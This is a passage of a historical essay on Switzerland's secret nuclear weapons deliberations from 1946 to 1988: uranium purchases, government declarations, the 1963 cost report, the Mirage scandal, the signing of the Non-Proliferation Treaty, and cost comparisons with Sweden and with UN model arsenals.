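In secret guidelines of 1946, Kobelt told Scherrer's commission to work towards a bomb, but Switzerland had no uranium. That April a member of the commission, Professor Stueckelberg, appealed for some to King Leopold III of Belgium, who was then in Geneva. Swiss officials sought uranium from China in 1947 and also approached South Africa. Cerutti's chapter in Fleury and Zala's *Wissenschaft und Aussenpolitik* (2012) follows these attempts up to the Belgian contract of 1954, which secured ten tonnes from the mines of Katanga.

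Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 70 kilograms of uranium-235. At the 36 kilograms Magnusson allowed for a Swedish bomb, that was enough for at most two weapons, and only if a plant could extract all of it. The army's half was a stock for experiments. According to Stussi-Lauterburg, the files on the purchase were stamped secret, but in September 1958 a member of parliament, Alfred Schaller, described it in an illustrated magazine and wrote that tons of the material were stored at the Wimmis powder factory.

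In December 1955 the finance minister, Hans Streuli, told the ministers responsible for defence that Switzerland would be much stronger with tactical nuclear weapons. Officers' associations were making similar proposals. De Montmollin's secret commission followed in 1957 and finished its study that autumn. The Military Department presented the study to the Federal Council on 31 May 1958.

According to its title, the study was about the possibilities of manufacturing nuclear weapons in Switzerland, but Cerutti describes its contents as exclusively military and political. Its unanimous conclusion was that the army needed the weapons. It did not work out a reactor design, a timetable or a price, all of which FOA had attempted in 1948.

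### The declaration of July 1958

Ministers acted before considering this study because the public was already arguing about nuclear weapons. In May 1958 Fritz Giovanoli, a Social Democratic member of parliament, launched a committee to seek a complete ban on nuclear arms. His party was divided, and 35 leading Social Democrats and trade unionists publicly opposed him on 10 June. Later that month 53 Geneva pastors and professors warned the authorities against the bomb. The Federal Council banned an international meeting against nuclear weapons, planned for 5 July in Basel, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the theologian Karl Barth were due to attend.

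Cerutti reconstructs what happened inside the government from the diary of Markus Feldmann, the justice minister. On 27 June Feldmann told his colleagues that it was high time to take a position and announce it. He wanted to be able to ask opponents whether they supported national defence and, if so, with what weapons. Streuli and the foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, backed him strongly. Chaudet complained that he had spent four months asking for a meeting of the ministers' defence committee. He then drafted a declaration, which the Federal Council revised and published on 11 July.

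In the declaration, the government presented nuclear weapons as one of the most effective means of preserving Swiss independence and protecting neutrality, and told the Military Department to continue its studies and report in due course. Foreign readers could easily take this as a decision to buy. When the Soviet news agency Tass attacked the declaration in August, the government replied through the newspapers that it had only laid down a principle and had not finally decided to acquire any nuclear weapons.

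The declaration shows that ministers wanted to end a domestic controversy on their own terms. It is poor evidence that they had weighed the bomb against its cost, because no one had given them a cost estimate.

### The condition of October 1958

On 7 October Bindschedler gave Sweden's ambassador a much narrower position, that the question would arise only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain lost their monopoly on nuclear weapons. In July the government had justified the weapons by their effectiveness, a reason that did not depend on how many other countries had them. Under Bindschedler's condition, Switzerland would wait for another country to acquire them first.

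Stussi-Lauterburg takes the condition to be the government's real policy and writes that ministers did not intend to make Switzerland the fourth nuclear power. The condition was also a convenient thing to tell a foreign diplomat two months after the Soviet protest. The government's next step fits either reading. In a secret order of 23 December, it told the Military Department to study the effects of nuclear weapons, their purchase abroad and their manufacture at home, and to step up the search for Swiss uranium. Enquiries abroad had to respect neutrality and involve the foreign ministry. Any money had to appear as a separate item in the budget, which would have made a large programme hard to hide from parliament.

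Chaudet's department was busy reorganising the army and did little with the order in 1959. On 13 February 1960, France exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Sahara. That made four nuclear powers, which met Bindschedler's condition on a literal reading.

### Buying, sharing or building

A month later, on 14 March, Jakob Annasohn, chief of the General Staff, told Chaudet that it was time to approach foreign governments. Chaudet agreed within a week and sent Petitpierre a list.

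| Country | What Chaudet proposed in March 1960 |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain, Soviet Union | Buy weapons on strictly commercial terms |
| France | Buy weapons, and help pay for French tests in return for taking part in them |
| Sweden | Help pay for research and tests aimed at making weapons |

Chaudet presumably included the Soviet Union, the most likely attacker, because a neutral country could not easily ask only one side. Petitpierre's answer of 30 March was so sharp that he later sent a milder version. He expected all three established nuclear powers to refuse, and thought it would be even worse if only Moscow agreed, to embarrass Switzerland. He predicted that other countries would accuse the Swiss of sabotaging the international conferences then in progress and laugh at them for imitating France. At home, he thought, opponents would say that the government was trying to forestall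 the coming votes on nuclear arms.

He was probably right that the Americans would refuse. In April 1960 Eisenhower approved a policy of not providing nuclear warheads to Sweden, and Switzerland had no better claim to them. The weakness of the proposed partnership with Sweden was that the Swedish parliament had permitted only protection research since 1958, so there was no Swedish weapons programme for the Swiss to help finance.

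On 5 April the Federal Council refused Chaudet permission and ruled that any future enquiry abroad would need a new decision. Petitpierre told his colleagues he did not object to further studies or to staying in touch with Sweden. Cerutti thinks changes in the government helped Petitpierre win. Two Social Democrats, Hans-Peter Tschudi and Willy Spühler, had joined it after the election of December 1959, and Friedrich Traugott Wahlen, who was wary of nuclear weapons, had replaced Feldmann a year earlier.

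The refusal also showed that Bindschedler's condition, the end of the monopoly, was at most a reason to think again. There was now a fourth nuclear power, and the Swiss government still would not even ask anyone for a price.

The decision stopped the approaches, and the historian Peter Braun, whom Cerutti cites, describes it as finally blocking the officers' ambitions. The officers kept asking, however, and in 1963 Eugen Studer, the General Staff's head of planning, pressed for new enquiries abroad. Bindschedler replied on 4 July, endorsing a study that found the prospects discouraging but suggested that ordinary General Staff contacts might secretly cover the subject. In October Studer still considered a commercial purchase possible, particularly from France. Home production was the only option the planners could examine in detail without new permission.

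### Two votes and a test ban

Swiss citizens had meanwhile voted twice on nuclear arms. Giovanoli's movement proposed a constitutional ban on making, importing, transporting, storing or using them. The Social Democratic Party proposed that any decision to acquire nuclear arms require voters' approval. Stussi-Lauterburg gives the results of both votes.

| | Ban, 1 April 1962 | Compulsory vote, 26 May 1963 |
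|---|---|---|
| For | 286,895 (35%) | 274,061 (38%) |
| Against | 537,138 (65%) | 451,238 (62%) |
| Cantons for | 4 | 4½ |
| Cantons against | 18 | 17½ |

Geneva, Vaud, Neuchâtel and Ticino supported both proposals, and Basel-City, which counts as half a canton, supported the second. International tension probably hurt both campaigns. East Germany had built the Berlin Wall eight months before the first vote, and the Cuban missile crisis came seven months before the second.

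In a speech in October 1946, Wahlen called every atomic bomb on Swiss soil a magnet for surprise attack. Supporters of the ban later reprinted the speech, but by 1961 Wahlen was foreign minister and opposed the ban. He told a parliamentary committee that he stood by the speech as a response to the circumstances of 1946, but that smaller nuclear weapons had since appeared and the constitution should not restrict the country's options.

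The Federal Council opposed the second proposal, arguing that a public vote was incompatible with military secrecy. Citizens might decide wrongly if the government kept the details secret, but if it revealed them, a supplier might refuse to deliver or an enemy might learn how the weapons worked. The argument had some merit for a purchase from abroad, but it would also have justified keeping almost any major weapons decision from the voters.

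Cerutti argues that the votes encouraged the officers and practically obliged the government to keep the option open. But the results did not show that the public approved of a Swiss bomb, because a citizen could dislike nuclear weapons and still vote against banning them for good, as Wahlen's position shows.

The government kept the nuclear option open again in August 1963, when it joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which Sweden had already signed. Chaudet opposed the decision, arguing that signing would align Switzerland with one group of powers against France and China. Wahlen won with humanitarian arguments and the assurance that the treaty left Switzerland free to acquire nuclear weapons. The official announcement also reserved that freedom, which evidently worried Moscow. Tudda's *Reconciling Neutrality and Reality* reports a Soviet complaint that Switzerland might turn peaceful nuclear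 technology into weapons.

### The MAP report

On 4 April 1963, seven weeks before the second vote, the General Staff asked three physicists to find out whether Switzerland could make nuclear weapons itself. Paul Schmid, Walter Winkler and Urs Hochstrasser did the work voluntarily, in addition to their normal jobs. Hochstrasser was the government's delegate for atomic energy and had been its first science attaché in Washington. Hans Ulrich Jost, writing in Fleury and Zala, notes that Hochstrasser repeatedly insisted he was interested only in civilian nuclear technology.

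Their unsigned 58-page report, dated 15 November 1963, was called *Möglichkeiten einer eigenen Atomwaffen-Produktion* ("Possibilities of producing our own nuclear weapons", or MAP). According to Cerutti, it was the first Swiss study to examine the scientific side of the question. Stussi-Lauterburg writes that the Americans apparently heard about the study while the physicists were still working on it, and were dismayed.

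The physicists saw two serious obstacles. Switzerland had too few qualified specialists, and it had nowhere to test a weapon, whereas Sweden had its empty north and a coast. In April 1964 Studer proposed testing weapons in underground caverns, which the Moscow treaty allowed. He wanted a site that the army could close off completely within a radius of 2 to 3 kilometres, an area of 13 to 28 square kilometres.

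The report gave separate prices for enriched-uranium bombs and plutonium bombs. The averages below are simple divisions of the totals.

| | Enriched uranium | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Total (million francs) | 720 | 2,100 |
| Period | 35 years | 27 years |
| Average per year (million francs) | 20.6 | 77.8 |

Stussi-Lauterburg attributes these figures to a calculation by Studer on 28 November 1963, but Cerutti finds them in the report itself, completed two weeks earlier. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Annasohn discussed the report with the ministers' defence committee on 28 November. The uranium total included an initial 20 million francs for research, less than 3 per cent of the whole. Annasohn told the ministers that this research would take three years and was needed for a firmer conclusion.

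Neither total included aircraft or missiles. The physicists thought Switzerland could probably afford nuclear weapons if it did not hurry. They expected spending to stay below 200 million francs a year while the plants were being built and to average far less. At 200 million a year, the uranium budget would have lasted less than four years, so the ceiling probably reflects the more expensive plutonium programme.

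In April 1961 the Federal Council had asked parliament for 871 million francs to buy 100 Mirage fighters, a price that later rose steeply. By the physicists' estimates, a 35-year uranium programme would have cost less than the aircraft that were to carry its bombs. Annasohn called home production technically possible and financially reasonable, but admitted that it certainly did not fit into the army's existing financial plans. As in Sweden, "affordable" meant that the state could find the money, without settling what the army would have to give up.

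Spühler objected on other grounds. He called a Swiss strategic deterrent nonsense and said that if he had to decide immediately on making nuclear weapons, he would say no. He feared the weapons would attract nuclear strikes even if Switzerland declared them purely defensive, and that the project would take young graduates away from industry. Officers had argued the opposite about strikes in 1957. According to The Independent, they feared the Russians would make a Switzerland without the bomb their first target. This disagreement over how an attacker would behave mattered more than the price, and the physicists' figures could not resolve it. The committee reached no decision. The Federal Council received a shorter version of the report dated 5 December and only asked for more studies.

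### Why uranium came out cheaper

In the Swiss report, plutonium would have cost almost three times as much as uranium, whereas on Magnusson's 1955 figures for Sweden, enriched uranium from gas diffusion would have cost about 60 per cent more than plutonium over ten years. Neither Cerutti nor Stussi-Lauterburg breaks down the Swiss totals or explains the difference.

The longer Swiss timescale cannot be the reason if the Swiss had the same kind of plant in mind. A diffusion plant was expensive to run, so making three devices a year for 35 years would have increased plutonium's cost advantage. On Magnusson's figures, the total would have been about 2,375 million kronor with a diffusion plant and 1,300 million with plutonium.

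More likely, the Swiss were counting on centrifuges, which Magnusson had not costed. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects towards the wall, and it uses much less electricity than diffusion. The General Staff was interested in the method, but in April 1964 Annasohn was still asking for money to help settle the question of centrifuges. If the estimate of 720 million francs, the lower of the two, assumed centrifuges, it depended on a technology the Swiss had not yet mastered.

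The two plans may also have covered different things. The plutonium total might include a larger output, or reactors the Swedes expected to share with a civilian programme. Fuel was a problem on either route. Fifty bombs with 36 kilograms of uranium-235 each would have required at least 250 tonnes of natural uranium, 25 times what Switzerland had bought from Belgium. Foreign sellers were also watching what the Swiss did with nuclear materials. Tritium, a form of hydrogen, is used both in wristwatches and to strengthen nuclear explosions. According to Tudda, the US Atomic Energy Commission let two Swiss companies buy it in May 1963 only after the Swiss science attaché gave his personal assurance that his government would accept American safeguards.

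### Fifty bombs or five hundred

Accounts of the arsenal that Switzerland wanted differ by a factor of ten, mainly because they describe different documents.

| Arsenal | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|
| 50 aircraft bombs of 60–100 kilotons | Annasohn's remarks to ministers, 28 November 1963; General Staff planning paper, 4 May 1964 |
| More than 500 warheads of up to 100 kilotons | Secret recommendation by the chief of staff, made by 1963, according to The Independent |
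| 30 bombs of one megaton, for retaliation | An option in the same recommendation |

The figure of 50 bombs has the clearest history. Annasohn told the ministers that the physicists had worked from several assumed levels of armament, the first being 50 bombs that a Mirage could carry. He personally thought 50 too few to make an effective force or justify the investment, and said the size of the arsenal was still completely open. The planning paper of May 1964 again gave 50 bombs as the first level of demand. Some later accounts mention about 100 bombs and artillery shells as well. Cerutti and Stussi-Lauterburg cite no document for that number in their accounts of these years, and it may describe a later stage of the same plan.

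The Independent took its much higher figure from documents that the Swiss press had published. The figure is compatible with Annasohn's view that 50 bombs were not enough, but although the military wanted that many, the government never adopted it.

The 720 million francs almost certainly did not cover 500 warheads. If it had, each would have cost 1.4 million francs. Magnusson estimated that a device made using gas diffusion would cost 26 to 29 million kronor, depending on output, and a krona was worth only a little less than a franc. If the money was for the first 50 bombs, each would have cost 14.4 million francs with uranium or 42 million with plutonium. The same plants could then have made more bombs at a lower cost each, so Annasohn's complaint about the investment was also an argument for a larger arsenal.

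## Switzerland steps back, 1964–1988

The physicists' report of November 1963 outlined a modest next step for the Federal Council, three years of research at about 20 million francs. On 28 February 1964, Chaudet told his fellow ministers that the Mirage fighters, which were to carry the Swiss bombs, would cost far more than parliament had approved. Chaudet admitted that the affair had long worried him, according to *Du Mirage au Gripen* (Modoux, 2014).

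### The Mirage overrun

In June 1961 parliament had approved 871 million francs for air force equipment, including 827.9 million for 100 Mirages with their spare parts and ammunition. The government had described the Mirage as a finished French design that needed only minor changes. Swiss officers and engineers then changed it so much that they were developing an aircraft while buying it. They chose American electronics over a French system, strengthened the airframe and adapted the aircraft to the mountain caverns where the air force kept its planes.

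Parliament's inquiry into the affair traced how the expected overrun grew (*Bericht der vom Nationalrat und vom Ständerat eingesetzten Kommissionen an die Eidgenössischen*, Bundesblatt, 1964).

| Date | Expected extra cost (million francs) |
|---|---|
| 13 July 1961 | 43–48 |
| 24 July 1961 | 85 |
| Late 1961 | 95 |
| July 1963 | At least 200 |
| April 1964 | 576 |

Chaudet did not inform the Federal Council before his department signed the contracts with the French manufacturer on 25 July 1961, the day after its procurement office arrived at the figure of 85 million.

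On 24 April 1964 the government asked parliament for another 576 million francs, 356 million for the aircraft and 220 million for inflation. Stussi-Lauterburg also gives the total as 567 million in his summary, evidently because he swapped two digits. Members of parliament felt duped, according to the Swiss Federal Archives' *Der Mirage-Skandal*, and they set up the first parliamentary inquiry in the modern Swiss state's history.

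The inquiry reported on 1 September. It found that even the new request was too small, because 100 aircraft would cost 1,500 to 1,700 million francs and the two credits together came to about 1,400 million. Cancelling the purchase would have wasted about 850 million. The inquiry therefore recommended 57 aircraft, and parliament cut the order to that number. The inquiry also agreed with critics that the administration had misled parliament. It believed parliament would never have approved 100 aircraft in 1961 if members had known the full price.

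The cut weakened the nuclear plan directly, because the Mirage was to carry the first 50 bombs. The original order included 79 fighters, with most of the rest equipped for reconnaissance, while the reduced order included only 36 fighters. The inquiry also doubted the value of attacking distant ground targets, because distance makes targets harder to find and steeply increases the risk to the aircraft. Accuracy matters less with a nuclear bomb, but the aircraft must still reach the target area.

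The plan also lost its main supporters. Annasohn left at the end of 1964, and Primault had to resign as commander of the air force. Chaudet stayed until he resigned in November 1966, but with much less authority.

### Twenty million francs or one specialist

On 24 April 1964, the day of the Mirage request, Annasohn asked Chaudet for the 20 million francs of nuclear research money. He wanted to search for uranium in Switzerland, get closer to settling the centrifuge question, and study weapons technology and ways of testing. The sum was only 3.5 per cent of what the government was seeking for the Mirage, but it was the first instalment of a programme that the General Staff estimated at 720 million francs or more. The department presenting that estimate had just been wrong about the cost of the Mirage by hundreds of millions.

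Schmid, one of the three physicists behind the 1963 report, wanted the research to be done openly. On 14 May Annasohn told Chaudet that he agreed with Schmid, who found it against his character to lie constantly about his work. Schmid and Annasohn thought the government could safely be honest, because preliminary research did not commit it to acquiring weapons. Nothing came of the suggestion. The ministers had just lost parliament's trust over an aircraft and were unlikely to announce research on an atomic bomb.

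On 5 June the Federal Council took note of the physicists' report and gave two departments about three years to prepare the documents for a decision. But it limited the Military Department's spending to one specialist on the General Staff, and repeated that the department needed the Council's permission before approaching anyone abroad. The work was meant to be secret, but that December Helmut Hubacher, a Social Democratic member of parliament, asked whether the department had a body working on nuclear weapons and who belonged to it.

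Stussi-Lauterburg calls the Mirage affair the decisive turn in the Swiss nuclear effort, and Cerutti also treats it as a turning point. The dates support them, since ministers asked for more studies in December 1963 and six months later funded almost none. They made that decision before the inquiry began its work, so they were reacting to the cost overrun and the public anger about it, not to the inquiry's findings.

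But several ministers had been sceptical before the overrun. The Federal Council had refused enquiries abroad in 1960, and Spühler had spoken against a Swiss bomb in November 1963. The affair probably did less to change these ministers' minds than to give them a good reason to refuse. If the Federal Council had granted the 20 million francs, the research would have ended in 1967, when negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty were well advanced. The officers would have had a firmer cost estimate and perhaps a working centrifuge, but they would still have needed a majority in the Federal Council and a credit from parliament.

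### Celio and the 400 warheads

Government policy was now contradictory. The Federal Council had never withdrawn its 1958 declaration in favour of nuclear weapons, but it was paying only one man to study them. In 1965 Chaudet asked his colleagues to resolve the contradiction, and in October they agreed that civilian uses of nuclear energy had priority.

In January 1966 they nevertheless approved studies of uranium centrifuges and of fast breeder reactors, which produce more fissile material than they consume. Both technologies had civilian uses but could also supply material for a bomb. The Transport and Energy Department was to lead the work, but the Military Department's technical staff had a share in it.

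That June a government paper on military defence stated that Switzerland would have to decide about nuclear weapons only if they spread further. France and China had both tested bombs since Bindschedler set his condition in 1958, so the government had in effect made that condition harder to meet. Some officers did not want to wait. Gustav Däniker argued in a 1966 book that a limited number of well-protected nuclear missiles in the Alps would make Switzerland impregnable.

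Nello Celio, who took over the Military Department in January 1967, was surprised to learn what his colleagues had approved a year earlier. He wrote to them on 27 May that centrifuge and breeder studies under his department clearly suggested an intention to develop atomic bombs. He wanted the department to stay out of them and personally saw no use in them, even for civilian purposes. His planners hoped for a working group that would grow from 15 to 52 full-time members over five years, but Celio allowed two or three people.

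The General Staff continued planning with those few. In 1968 its operations section estimated that developing and acquiring nuclear weapons would cost 100 to 175 million francs a year and, after 15 years, give Switzerland 400 warheads for its aircraft, its missile launchers and a guided missile it had yet to buy. The totals below assume that the spending lasted all 15 years. The 1963 column assumes that that year's lower estimate covered the first 50 bombs.

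| | 1963 estimate | 1968 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Enriched uranium | Enriched uranium |
| Warheads | 50 | 400 |
| Period | 35 years | 15 years |
| Average per year (million francs) | 20.6 | 100–175 |
| Total (million francs) | 720 | 1,500–2,625 |
| Per warhead (million francs) | 14.4 | 3.8–6.6 |

On these figures, 400 warheads would have cost two to nearly four times as much as 50. The additional 350 would have cost 2.2 to 5.4 million francs each, far less than the average for the first 50. This fits Annasohn's complaint in 1963 that 50 bombs did not justify the investment.

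The annual cost, however, was five to eight times that of 1963. The inquiry had reported planned military spending of about 1,600 million francs a year for 1965–69, and the programme would have taken 6 to 11 per cent of this. The Swedish device group had expected its programme to take at most 5 per cent, and its totals included aircraft or missiles.

Most of a defence budget goes on salaries, upkeep and existing contracts. The Swiss plan left about 1,630 million francs for new equipment over the five years, or 326 million a year, and the Mirage overrun took 476 million of the total. Nuclear weapons would have taken nearly a third of the annual sum at the lower estimate and more than half at the upper, so officers who wanted self-propelled artillery or modern anti-aircraft guns had good reason to object.

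In May 1968 Celio rejected a secret coordinating committee that the planners had proposed. The chief of the General Staff had the proposal reconsidered and this time won approval. Celio then moved to the Finance Department on 1 July, the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and opposition to the project now came from there. In 1969 the federal finance administration refused to include 1.5 million francs for centrifuges in the 1970 budget.

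That was a tiny sum compared with the cost of an arsenal. But the planners were probably counting on centrifuges, and if so, the refusal meant their estimate depended on a machine that nobody was paying to develop.

### The treaty without a price

Celio doubted the value of a Swiss bomb, but he also thought it wrong to sign the treaty without getting something in return. These views are compatible, because a state can reasonably ask for concessions for giving up an option it does not expect to use, as long as other states think it might use it. Stussi-Lauterburg does not record what Celio wanted. Celio's bargaining position was weak because he was himself limiting the project to two or three people, and a foreign government that knew this would have seen little reason to make concessions.

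Spühler, now foreign minister, did not wait for an offer before proposing on 20 August 1968, the day after Sweden signed, that Switzerland sign too. He told the Federal Council that the treaty would do no serious military harm, since nuclear weapons seemed unlikely to improve the country's defences. The next day Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three main sponsors, and the Federal Council put off its decision for fifteen months.

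Spühler defended the treaty before parliamentary committees in May 1969. He acknowledged that it was incomplete, because France and China stayed outside, and that signing meant giving up nuclear weapons for at least 25 years. He still thought it was the most the great powers would accept. Civilian nuclear energy could continue, and he considered the inspections tolerable. He warned that if Switzerland refused, people abroad would wonder what it really wanted to do with nuclear technology. He added that Swedish officials, whom the Swiss had consulted, regarded signing as a duty for neutral states.

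He also argued against the military case. The army wanted tactical weapons for a limited nuclear war, but he told the committees that this idea was politically and technically unrealistic. Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 27 November 1969.

The Swiss National Museum attributes Switzerland's signature to pressure from the superpowers but doesn't describe any demand or threat. American officials had been uneasy about Swiss intentions since 1961, and Spühler's warning about foreign suspicion shows that ministers cared what other governments thought. But a government under heavy pressure would be unlikely to have delayed signing for fifteen months because of the invasion of another country, and then to have taken more than seven years to ratify.

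Opposition in parliament, especially in the upper house, the Council of States, explains only part of the delay in ratification that Cerutti blames on it. The Federal Council did not send parliament its message on the treaty until 30 October 1974, almost five years after Switzerland signed and about two-thirds of the way through the wait for ratification. The Council of States, which considered the treaty first, initially sent it back with a request for a further report. Switzerland ratified the treaty on 9 March 1977. Pressure from abroad may explain why Switzerland signed at all, but by then its government had been refusing to pay for a bomb for five years.

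### Twenty-seven meetings

On 30 April 1969, seven months before Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Military Department set up a Working Committee for Nuclear Issues with a scientific advisory council. The committee was meant to give Switzerland the specialist knowledge of a threshold state, so that the government could still choose nuclear weapons if the treaty broke down.

The committee cost very little. Its budget for 1970 to 1972 totaled 67,949.30 francs, including pay for two physicists who served for a time on the advisory council. That is about 22,650 francs a year, or roughly 1/4,400 of the lower annual estimate from 1968. The committee met 27 times in almost twenty years, or less than once every eight months.

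These sums understate what the option cost, because most of the relevant expertise came from civilian research, which the committee did not pay for. Specialists had trained at Diorit, the heavy-water research reactor at Würenlingen, and their skills would also have been useful for weapons. When the reactor closed, the chief of the General Staff, Johann Jakob Vischer, called the loss militarily harmless and wanted to concentrate on enrichment instead. He also complained that he could not clearly see any will, at least in the government, to become a threshold state.

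He had reason to complain. After parliament agreed to ratification, the committee gave up its advisory council, though a slightly amended decree let the committee continue from 1977. Josef Feldmann then defined the committee's purpose in a staff paper. He argued that Switzerland should take every step the treaty permitted to secure threshold status and keep it for the long term. From 1979 the committee also had orders to update a technical study of how Switzerland could reach threshold status, which suggests that the country had not yet reached it.

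Most of this work soon moved away from bombs, and the committee spent more and more time on protection against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, which can destroy electronics. The chief of armament, whose post parliament had demanded after the Mirage affair, steered its discussions away from trigger mechanisms. His staff were also best qualified to judge how hard a weapon would be to build.

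The members even lost track of the uranium Switzerland already had. They discussed several times how the country might buy and store natural uranium as a precaution, but nobody mentioned the five and a half tonnes already stored at Wimmis. In August 1981 the Federal Council lifted the secrecy around this stock and placed it under international control. The Council evidently believed it was disclosing the stock for the first time, although an illustrated magazine had reported it in 1958.

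On the last day of 1985 the committee's chairman, Gérard de Loës, asked the defence minister, Jean-Pascal Delamuraz, to have the Federal Council confirm officially that Switzerland still wanted to be a threshold state. Delamuraz was reluctant, and in 1986 de Loës began to talk about dissolving the committee. In 1987 Paul Rechsteiner, a member of parliament, asked whether it still existed and why. The government confirmed that it did, but said it had not decided whether to extend the committee beyond 1988. The members then voted to dissolve the committee, with one abstention. The minister responsible, Arnold Koller, approved the decision on 1 November 1988, and the committee ceased to exist at the end of the year.

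### Germany and NATO

The committee was preparing for the treaty to fail and West Germany to build a bomb. West Germany signed the treaty on 28 November 1969, one day after Switzerland, and ratified it in 1975. Each year the treaty held, a Swiss hedge against Germany became harder to justify. In 1985 the German military attaché, who knew the committee's studies by author and title, asked for some of them. The committee's secretary proposed a partial exchange for German material. Stussi-Lauterburg infers that other countries were also preparing, at least on paper, for the treaty to collapse.

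West German restraint is a better explanation for the fading of the threshold policy than for the refusal of 1964. Nobody in Bern could know then what West Germany would do, and that uncertainty was a reason to finish the research.

Swiss leaders may also have felt safe because NATO members surrounded the country on three sides. The alliance had its own reasons to stop a Soviet army in West Germany, whether or not the Swiss contributed. In 1965, Swedish officials made a similar argument about American protection, but neither Stussi-Lauterburg nor Cerutti cites a Swiss minister who gave NATO's protection as a reason for stepping back from nuclear weapons.

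The protection already existed in 1957, when de Montmollin's commission still thought the army needed nuclear weapons. According to the Swiss National Museum, NATO's adoption of tactical nuclear weapons made Swiss officers want their own. Confidence in the alliance may have made it easier for ministers to go without a bomb, but it cannot by itself explain why they declared their support for one in 1958 but would pay for only a single specialist in 1964.

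## How the estimates compare with other evidence on cost

Between 1953 and 1968, Swedish and Swiss planners estimated the cost of arsenals of 30 to 400 weapons. Their estimates are in the prices of the time and do not all include the same costs. The Swedish totals below come from Jonter and the Swiss ones from Stussi-Lauterburg. The first two rows assume ten years of full production, and the Swiss rows for 1963 assume 50 bombs.

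| Estimate | Weapons | Period | Total (millions) | Per weapon (millions) | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden 1953, two reactors | 30–50 | 10 years | 788 kronor | 16–26 | Production |
| Sweden 1955, plutonium | 50 | 10 years | 800 kronor | 16 | Production |
| Sweden 1962, cheapest | 100 | 10–16 years | 1,115 kronor | 11.2 | Production, aircraft |
| Sweden 1962, most expensive | 100 | 10–16 years | 1,988 kronor | 19.9 | Production, aircraft, missiles, submarines |
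| Sweden 1965 | 100 | Not known | 1,950 kronor | 19.5 | Production, carriers, testing, development |
| Switzerland 1963, uranium | 50 | 35 years | 720 francs | 14.4 | Research, production |
| Switzerland 1963, plutonium | 50 | 27 years | 2,100 francs | 42 | Research, production |
| Switzerland 1968, uranium | 400 | 15 years | 1,500–2,625 francs | 3.8–6.6 | Development, acquisition |

The Swedish price per weapon rose only from 16 million kronor in 1955 to 19.5 million in 1965, despite inflation and the addition of carriers and tests. The larger arsenal probably explains this, because many of the costs were fixed and could be spread over more weapons.

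Converting the costs into dollars would not make the rows comparable. In *Costing Nuclear Programs*, a secret article from about 1965 that the CIA released in 1994, Smith warned that official exchange rates may not reflect what money buys in each country's nuclear industry. His example was the French gas diffusion plant at Pierrelatte, which would cost 25 to 50 per cent more than a similar American plant, even after he adjusted the American price for inflation. He preferred to measure a programme's cost in local currency against the country's own economy. For Sweden and Switzerland, the defence budget is a convenient yardstick.

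### The United Nations' model arsenals

In December 1966 the United Nations General Assembly asked for an expert report on the effects of nuclear weapons and the cost of acquiring them. Twelve consultants, acting in a personal capacity, completed it in October 1967. Their report, *Effects of the possible use of nuclear weapons* (United Nations, 1968), estimates the cost of several model nuclear forces.

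| Force, built up over ten years | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 10 plutonium warheads of 20 kilotons | 104 |
| 100 plutonium warheads of 20 kilotons | 188 |
| 100 plutonium warheads, 30–50 bombers and 50 missiles with a range of 3,000 km | 1,700 |
| 15–20 early weapons, 20–30 hydrogen bombs, 10–15 bombers, 100 missiles and two missile submarines | 5,600 |

Going from 10 warheads to 100 added $84 million, or less than $1 million for each extra warhead. But adding bombers and missiles to the 100 warheads multiplied the cost by nine.

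The warhead prices are not an independent check on the Swedish estimates. Martin Fehrm, the head of FOA, was one of the twelve consultants, and the figures for the 100-warhead programme came largely from a Swedish study made for the report. That study covered plants producing 40, 80 and 160 kilograms of plutonium a year. AE had compared reactors with the two larger outputs in 1964, so the study may well have reused AE's work.

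The consultants could compare the Swedish study's estimate of $12 million for one underground test with American experience. The United States had spent about $10.7 million, not counting the device, on a 1965 test on Amchitka Island in Alaska. The consultants concluded that the Swedish figure might well be realistic.

The Swedish study also shows why AE kept recommending a reactor built only for weapons. Using a power reactor to make 80 kilograms of plutonium a year would have halved the initial investment, from $77 million to $39 million, but raised the annual cost from $7.4 million to $21 million, mostly because of fuel. Over ten years, the power reactor would have cost $249 million and the weapons-only reactor $151 million.

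### The burden on Sweden and Switzerland

The United Nations consultants listed Sweden's 1964 defence spending as $774 million. Their model forces can therefore be compared with the plans of the Swedish device group, which can be measured against the proposed budget for 1962.

| Force | Estimate by | Share of Swedish defence budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100 warheads, no carriers | United Nations | 2.4% |
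| 100 weapons with attack aircraft | Device group | 3.2% |
| 100 weapons with missiles | Device group | About 5% |
| 100 warheads with 30–50 bombers | United Nations | 8% |
| 100 warheads with bombers and 50 missiles | United Nations | 22% |

The device group's cost estimate for weapons carried by aircraft looks reasonable if the air force already had the aircraft and could protect them. The consultants had included the cost of buying bombers, running them for ten years and defending their bases.

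The price for missiles is much more doubtful. The device group priced its missile programme at only 63 per cent more than its aircraft programme. The consultants expected 50 missiles with a range of about 1,000 kilometres to cost $440 million to $540 million, more than twice the price of a hundred warheads. A shorter-range battlefield missile would have been cheaper, but Saab had not yet developed one.

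The burden would have been heavier for Switzerland. The Swiss figure is blurred in the scan of the consultants' table, but its place in the ranking puts Swiss defence spending between $314 million and $369 million. Bombers and a hundred warheads would have cost nearly a fifth of that, and the force with missiles about half.

The consultants thought that only six or seven countries without nuclear weapons could spend an extra $170 million a year without diverting a major part of their technical resources from civilian work. They based the count on defence spending but did not name the countries. Sweden's defence spending ranked tenth in the world, just high enough to qualify, while Switzerland's ranked seventeenth.

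### What France and Britain spent

France expected to spend $8,400 million on its nuclear forces up to 1969, and Britain a similar amount. According to the United Nations report, nuclear forces took 13 per cent of the French military budget in 1960–64 and 18 per cent in 1965–70. The British share fell from 10 per cent in 1962–63 to 5 per cent in 1966–67, after Britain had paid for much of its bomber force.

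The consultants believed that a new nuclear power could end up spending close to the French and British totals within about ten years. It might start with a few bombs and some old bombers, but it would soon want delivery systems that an enemy could not easily destroy. They wrote that the price of a simple force had "hardly any credibility" as a lasting limit on spending. Fehrm, whose institute had worked on the device group's much lower estimate, signed this unanimous report.

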